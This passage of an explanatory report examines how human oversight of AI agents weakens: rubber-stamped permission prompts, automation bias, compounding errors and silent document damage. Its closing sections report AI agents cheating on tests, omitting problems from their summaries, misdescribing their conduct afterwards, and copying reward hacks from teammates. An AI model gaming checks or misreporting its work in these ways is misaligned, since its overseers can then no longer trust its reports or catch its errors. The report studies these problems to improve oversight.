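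### Why hedging helped in one study but not in another

Zhu and colleagues tried a similar idea in their work on verifiability and found almost no benefit. They ranked each model's responses by confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain while keeping the content, varying the share they rewrote from none to all. If the confidence scores had picked out the right responses to rewrite, rewriting only some of them should have worked best. Instead, rewriting all or none usually worked best, and the balanced verifiability score typically rose by less than 0.02. They conclude that models often give no sign, even in their internal scores, that an answer is wrong.

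Zhu and colleagues' results may differ from those of Steyvers and colleagues partly because the two studies used different raters. The people in the earlier study mostly lacked expertise in the questions and judged from the explanation alone, so "I am not sure" was one of the few useful clues they had. Zhu and colleagues used AI raters, which could draw on their own knowledge and assess the argument itself. A hedge adds little for a rater that has already found the error, or that finds the argument convincing regardless of its tone.

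The two studies also measured different things. Steyvers and colleagues asked readers for a probability, so a hedge that lowers an estimate from 90% to 60% ranks the answer lower and can improve AUROC. Zhu and colleagues asked for a verdict of right or wrong. Someone who is 60% sure will still say "right", so the same hedge would not change the study's score. That score also gives a quarter of its weight to wrong answers that raters had already judged right without an explanation. These may be plausible errors that the model is also confident about, and a hedge based on its confidence would miss them.

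Finally, the confidence scores were probably less informative in the later study. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure, and they measured its confidence before it wrote an explanation. Zhu and colleagues scored complete responses, including the model's argument for its answer. Seeing the argument may have made the model overconfident, as seeing a patch seems to have done for the programming agents. One of Zhu and colleagues' measures, the average probability of all the words in a response, also depends on how predictable the wording is, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

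Neither study shows which of these differences matters most. Researchers could test this by giving the same hedged answers to laypeople, experts and AI raters, and asking each group for a probability and a verdict. Until then, hedging looks most useful for readers who cannot judge the content themselves but can refer doubtful answers to someone who can. Hedging can convey only the doubt reflected in the model's scores, so confident errors will still come without a warning.

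## Autonomy and the weakening of human approval

A confidence score can guide review only if someone reviews the work. People often review an agent's work at a checkpoint, where work stops until a person or program has checked it. Coding agents, for example, may ask permission before they run a command or change a file. People can turn these requests off in the settings, which lowers the review rate *r*. If they leave the requests on but approve every one out of habit, *r* is still nominally 100%, but the detection rate *d* falls because they rarely read what they approve.

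### Switching approval off

Users can approve each action, approve a whole plan at the start, or tell the agent always to allow a certain kind of action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a trade-off between fatigue and security. A standing approval spares the user repeated prompts but also covers later actions the user never considered. Prompts also differ in how much information they give the user to judge by. A plan or a display of the changed lines in a file is fairly informative, whereas most requests to run a command show only the command.

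*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. The researchers think uninformative prompts drive people to switch approval off, because otherwise they may have to answer hundreds in a session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky it is to work without prompts.

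Many people who keep permission prompts on don't read them closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

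Usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also show people removing checkpoints. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Why trust can grow faster than reliability

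People judge a system partly by its record, but they know only about the errors they notice. If they review everything, then

**perceived error rate = (1 − a)d**

The true error rate is 1 − *a*, which is higher by a factor of 1/*d*. The table applies this to the two systems from the opening section.

| | 80% accurate, 80% of errors caught | 95% accurate, 20% of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 5% |
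| Perceived error rate | 16% | 1% |
| Undetected error rate | 4% | 4% |

The true error rate falls to a quarter of its earlier level, but the perceived rate falls to a sixteenth. Someone who relies on the perceived rate would underestimate the older system's errors slightly and the newer system's errors by a factor of five. The perceived rate falls further than the true rate only because the detection rate drops. If *d* had stayed at 80%, the perceived rate would have fallen to 4%, which is also a quarter of its earlier level.

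Reviewing less can make the system look even better. If the reviewer checks only half of the newer system's outputs, she finds errors in 0.5% of all outputs instead of 1%. If she judges the system by how many problems she finds per week, it seems to have improved again, although more errors are getting through.

Errors that surface later partly correct this false impression. If a share *s* of the missed errors eventually surfaces, the perceived error rate becomes (1 − *a*)(*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*). With full review and *s* = 50%, it is 18% for the older system and 3% for the newer one, so the reviewer underestimates the newer system's errors by a factor of 1.7 instead of 5. Programmers benefit from this because faulty programs often crash, but someone who relies on an AI summary of a document may never learn what it got wrong.

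It can still be reasonable to check less, because (1 − *a*)*d* is also the chance that checking one output will catch an error, and the same effort therefore catches far fewer errors with the newer system. But it is a mistake to treat 1% as the error rate and give the system work for which a 5% error rate would be unacceptable. Like a developer who tracks only approval, the reviewer cannot tell whether the system is more accurate or its errors are harder to detect. To find out, someone has to plant known errors or recheck a sample more thoroughly.

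People's trust doesn't follow the formula exactly, since one alarming failure may matter more to a user than a hundred successes. But a long run without noticed errors usually encourages people to give the system more freedom.

### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

People grant coding agents more freedom as they gain experience using them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

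The longest stretches of work also grew. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. Most turns remained short, with a median of about 45 seconds.

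Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions one at a time, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Salerno and colleagues' survey gives this some support, as 69.2% of respondents said they stepped in while the agent was working and 52.3% said they checked the result afterwards.

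The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data less favourably, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users. They interrupt about 9% of turns, and many of those interruptions are unrelated to errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns.

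The comparison also leaves out refusals by new users. Someone asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing, which doesn't count as an interruption. The rise from 5% to 9% therefore doesn't show whether people intervene more or less in total.

Differences between users could also explain some of the pattern. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because that was the default setting.

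Results at Anthropic suggest that people can intervene less without the work getting worse. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a higher success rate doesn't show whether people noticed the remaining failures.

Experienced users therefore approve fewer individual actions and supervise more by watching and reviewing. This can work well in software, where people can test the result and often undo a change. Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

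People also seem to supervise agents less on more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled a person as involved when no one was.

### How many dangerous commands do people stop?

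In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, would replace manual approval as the default for most Claude Code subscribers. The company reported that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern routine commands. The approval rate doesn't measure how many of the dangerous requests people catch.

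To measure that, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the company was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers stopped 13.6% of them, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

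The testers also became less vigilant. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reported how often the two checks disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

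Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. People rejected 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The two checks therefore tended to miss the same commands, although the 5.2% figure comes from just six rejections.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify a change to the product. Some features of the study probably favoured the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would have had no consequences for them, and they may have assumed that the test environment was disposable. Developers protecting their own work might catch more bad commands. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

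The earlier post does report false alarms. That version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The post describes the classifier as better than no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action.

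The classifier also did better than manual approval in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

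People rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans and form an opinion about them. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach.

This difference helps make sense of Anthropic's continuing advice that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice is more reasonable if people check a few important changes closely instead of clicking through dozens of minor ones. It would help little if people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands whatever the circumstances.

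### Do fewer prompts make people more careful?

An independent study suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the tasks they had given it, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

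One group was asked to approve every action, and another saw only the requests that an AI model passed on to them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 53.9% in the group with the AI filter and about 40% in the group that set rules. The group that set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% for those who reviewed everything, even though they had fewer prompts to answer (an average of 10.9 instead of 18). All three groups felt highly in control.

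This difference may partly reflect who was still answering prompts. Cautious people who chose "never" didn't see the actions their rules blocked, so less cautious people were left to approve such actions. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the group with rules, so the comparison is not fully random. Even so, people with rules did not pay closer attention, though they were interrupted less often.

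Yan's participants did much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but they read descriptions in everyday language, and more than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary requests. Some of Yan's participants may also have been happy to have the insurance. The rarity of the dangerous command could account for part of the gap, since people often miss things they seldom encounter.

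### Why people miss rare failures

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens when factories and aircraft hand routine control to machines and keep people to watch for failures. She cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens. Operators also won't monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down its readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are, just as someone overseeing an AI agent can click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

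Bainbridge also pointed out that a company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the machine is doing it correctly. The operator gets less practice as the machine improves. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on operator training.

A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), found that training has limited effect on two related problems. Complacency, or insufficient monitoring of an automated system, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and people can't overcome it with simple practice. Automation bias is excessive reliance on a system's advice, which leads people to overlook problems the system fails to flag and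 to follow wrong recommendations. Neither training nor instructions prevent it.

A developer who approves commands while thinking about a program's design is in much the same position as those operators. But an industrial operator may have hours with nothing to do, whereas the developer has to answer a steady stream of requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Psychologists have studied that kind of task in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, and others have since found the same in many settings. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures from earlier experiments. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which specialists read the same breast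 scans in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a test where it was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item.

| Search task | Missed when more common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Typical experiments | 10% | 30% to 40% |
| Breast cancers, expert readers | 12% | 30% |
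| Illegal items in a game | 8% (items appearing over 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing under 0.15% of the time) |

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why this happens. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The increase in required evidence was about as large for radiologists and security officers as for novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average effect may be smaller than the published one.

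The shift was also larger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. An agent's user gets similar reassurance whenever an approved command causes no visible trouble, even if it causes hidden harm.

Because of this effect, *d* may fall as *a* rises, even if the errors are no harder to see. When a more accurate system makes errors rarer, the reviewer becomes readier to assume that an output is fine. The total number of missed errors usually still falls. In the breast cancer study, the miss rate was 2.5 times as high when cancer was rare. If reviewers of AI work responded in the same way, fewer errors would get through as long as the system's error rate fell by a factor of more than 2.5.

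At very low frequencies, a higher miss rate can roughly cancel out the effect of an item appearing less often. In the game, players would miss an item that appeared 1% of the time and had an 8% miss rate 8 times in 10,000 searches. They would miss one that appeared 0.15% of the time and had a 73% miss rate about 11 times. The players were also finding other items, so a reviewer who regularly catches ordinary mistakes may still overlook an unusual and dangerous one.

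All these studies involved searching images, so they are only indirect evidence about how people read commands or reports. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a hasty answer, which suggests adding a short delay or an undo button after approval. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to lapses of attention instead, and a chance to correct an answer won't help someone who never noticed the problem.

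Employers could also plant harmless test cases so that targets seem less rare, the approach studied in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. These tests would also measure *d* directly. Bainbridge warned against making the machine itself fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted tests avoid that problem if reviewers know that some requests are tests.

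### Professionals given faulty advice

Professionals can approve bad AI advice even when they know the subject well and have time to think. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

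Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those given the faulty advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores appear to average all six cases, so the drop on the three cases with errors may have been about twice as large. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

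The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better on their own. Part of the gap could come from losing the benefit of good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

People can keep following an AI system that has earned their trust even after it starts making mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

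Experienced doctors were harder to mislead in another study, described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Their diagnostic accuracy held steady even when wrong AI advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to the advice more. Experience helped in both studies, but how much it helps probably depends on the task and on how the system presents its advice.

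Doctors also do better when prompted to look harder at particular cases. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light rating from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two cues only together, so it cannot show whether the doctors benefited from knowing ChatGPT's general accuracy or from being told which recommendations to doubt.

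## Long unattended tasks and the agent's own reports

Someone who approves an agent's commands one at a time can see each step, even if they rarely stop a bad one. When an agent works for hours on its own, its user sees only the finished work and usually a short summary. By then, the agent may have built later steps on an early mistake and overwritten the versions that would have revealed it. The agent's summary is often the main evidence of what happened.

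In the formula for undetected harm, long tasks therefore lower both accuracy *a*, because more steps can go wrong, and the detection rate *d*, because the reviewer has less evidence to judge by.

### How small mistakes add up

If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and a single error spoils the result, the chance of completing *n* steps without error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With 99% success per step, 90% of 10-step runs are error-free but only 37% of 100-step runs are, and the chance falls to half at about 69 steps.

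Agents can also notice mistakes and fix them. If an agent repairs a share *c* of its slips before they do damage, then

**chance of a clean run = (1 − e(1 − c))^n**

If an agent repairs nine in ten of its slips, its effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its cumulative chance of failure doesn't reach 50% until about step 693. An agent that slipped twice as often but repaired 95% of its slips would have the same effective failure rate.

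An agent cannot report an error it hasn't noticed. Agents that are better at correcting their own work leave fewer errors, but they will have overlooked many of the ones that remain, so even an agent that reports honestly will describe that work as complete.

Long runs fail more often because errors compound, and whether anyone notices depends on the final check. Without repair, a 100-step run fails 63% of the time. A reviewer who catches 90% of the failures will accept a bad result in about 6% of runs. If seeing only the end product lowers her detection rate to 50%, that share rises to about 32%.

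### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent runs. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

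The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for the pattern. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate then behaves like radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For a task of length *t*, the success rate is 0.5^(*t*/T50), where T50 is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

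**T80 / T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32**

A constant failure rate therefore predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, METR's figures were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of only 0.18.

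In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that added a second parameter, *k*:

**success rate = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)**

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

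| | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | 32% | 1.4% |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 15% | 0.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR | 25% | not published |
| GPT-5, METR | 18% | not published |

The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. With GPT-5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while *k* = 0.6 gives about seven seconds. Ord also notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than his preferred one and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

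### Where the simple model fails

A falling failure rate could come from mixing easy and hard tasks rather than from agents becoming safer as they settle into a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes for half of the tasks and 10 hours for the other half. Across all tasks, 26% of attempts fail in the first 10 minutes. Of those still on track after an hour, only 2% fail in the next 10 minutes, because nearly all the attempts at hard tasks have already failed.

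In METR's data, an agent's chance of success varies a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length had offered the same 50% chance of success, METR's usual six runs per task would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Much of the failure therefore depends on which task the agent gets, rather than on slips that accumulate at a steady rate.

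Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves do not determine how the risk changes during a task. The same curve could come from tasks whose failure rate falls, stays constant or rises, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If the failure rate were constant within each task, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time would be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, which implies a *k* of about 1.6. That would mean the risk rises as a task goes on.

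This conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open-weight models, on an artificial task in which a program could check every step. In all four, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. The longer task also came with longer lists to work from, which seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones, even before errors compound.

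The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, and that difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

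The horizon estimates are too uncertain for a precise comparison with Ord's first model. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that one correction might cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, and that their 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer. Corrections of that size would raise GPT-5's ratio from 0.18 to 0.31, almost exactly what a constant failure rate predicts. However, METR could not rule out a cut as small as 0% or as large as 60%.

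Measurements are weakest for the long tasks that people now give to agents. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. It has since warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

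Horizons in everyday work may be much shorter. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But he estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap could come from that conversion.

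### Do errors become less systematic?

How a reviewer should check long work depends partly on whether an agent would make the same mistake again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same question at least 30 times. They divided the error into two parts:

**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0, and one whose errors come entirely from variance scores 1.

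Errors became less systematic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and for all the leading models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate.

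Long reasoning may be more a symptom of the problem than its cause, since an unsure model may try one approach after another. In the same study, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence. As models in the Qwen3 family got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and tended to become less systematic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

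Random error can fall even as its share of total error rises. If a model's total error falls from 40 to 10 while its incoherence, the random share of that error, rises from 25% to 50%, its random error drops from 10 to 5. The models in the study are also well behind those of late 2026.

METR's finding that GPT-5 failed some tasks every time doesn't necessarily conflict with this. On programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each attempt passed, so an agent that failed every attempt at a task but passed different tests each time would count as incoherent.

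Repeating a task makes random errors easier to find, because two runs will often disagree. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence in the study. But a user who runs a six-hour task once has no second run to compare it with, and averaging can't restore a deleted folder. Systematic errors recur across runs, so a reviewer needs other evidence to find them.

### Silent damage to documents

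A document can go wrong over many edits when nobody looks at the intermediate versions. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The researchers used pairs of instructions that cancel out, so they could measure damage without paying experts to check every edit. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. A program for each field compared the two versions and ignored harmless changes, such as writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg. Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

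The three best models damaged an average of 25% of the content by the end. The table compares their results with what would have happened if every round trip had done as much damage as the first.

| Model | Intact after 1 round trip | Intact after 10, at a constant rate of loss | Intact after 10, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
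| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |

Simple compounding again overestimates the damage, perhaps because some documents are much easier to damage than others and suffer most of their losses early. Most round trips left the document almost unchanged, and about 80% of the total damage came from occasional failures that lost at least 10 points at once. Such a failure had occurred in 14% of GPT-5.4's runs after the first round trip and in 55% by the end. A user who checked the first few edits and found them sound could easily conclude that the rest needed no checking.

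The type of damage also changed with capability. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it. A reader may notice that a ledger is shorter, but would probably need the original to notice a changed amount.

Longer documents fared worse. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those with 10,000. Giving models tools to edit files and run code didn't help, although the researchers used only a basic setup. The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models edited essentially without loss.

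The test is harsher than much office work, since few people ask for 20 major restructurings in a row without saving a copy. Models have also improved quickly, with OpenAI's score rising from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 in 16 months. Newer models would probably score higher. Anyone who keeps the original can also use a program to compare versions, which would reveal changes that the agent's summary doesn't mention.

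### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent's summary can mislead because the agent missed a problem or because it found one and left it out. Suppose an agent cannot find the March sales file and writes its analysis without it. The analysis can be accurate about every other month and still give the wrong total. In the study by Park and colleagues, people noticed missing steps far less often than contradictions, even though they had the full explanation to read. A manager who reads only a summary may not know that there should have been a March file.

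Agents can also reach a goal by breaking the rules and then present the result as a success. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules prohibit. To detect cheating, the institute used another AI model to read the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning and actions. That monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its counts as lower bounds.

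Asking the agent is a much weaker check. All five leading models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Some may have treated the shortcut as legitimate instead of trying to hide it, but their answers would still mislead a user who relied on them.

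### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly give long projects to teams of agents that read one another's work, so one agent can copy another's shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. "Reward hacking" means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it.

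Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by writing code specifically for it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Teams shared a file that listed earlier submissions and labelled each one "accepted" or "rejected".

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when they had no earlier work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty file and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

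Examples had an even larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. After seeing a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases. Copying is therefore not inevitable, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model.

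Cheats still spread after they were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still copied the approach. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label gives agents permission to copy a cheat, but that the code shows them a working method even if the cheat was rejected. The formula for undetected harm leaves out any damage an error does after it is caught, which is a mistake if the error stays where other agents can read it.

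Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Such copying also makes agents' errors more alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

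The habit of cheating carried over to new work only under some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a new agent was given only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

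The experiments probably overstate how often cheating would spread in ordinary projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. Early warnings help when a team does have a faulty test. With one cheater present, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning. That fell to 12 after one honest agent had named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. But once the shared file had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

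## High stakes and the proof of reliability they demand

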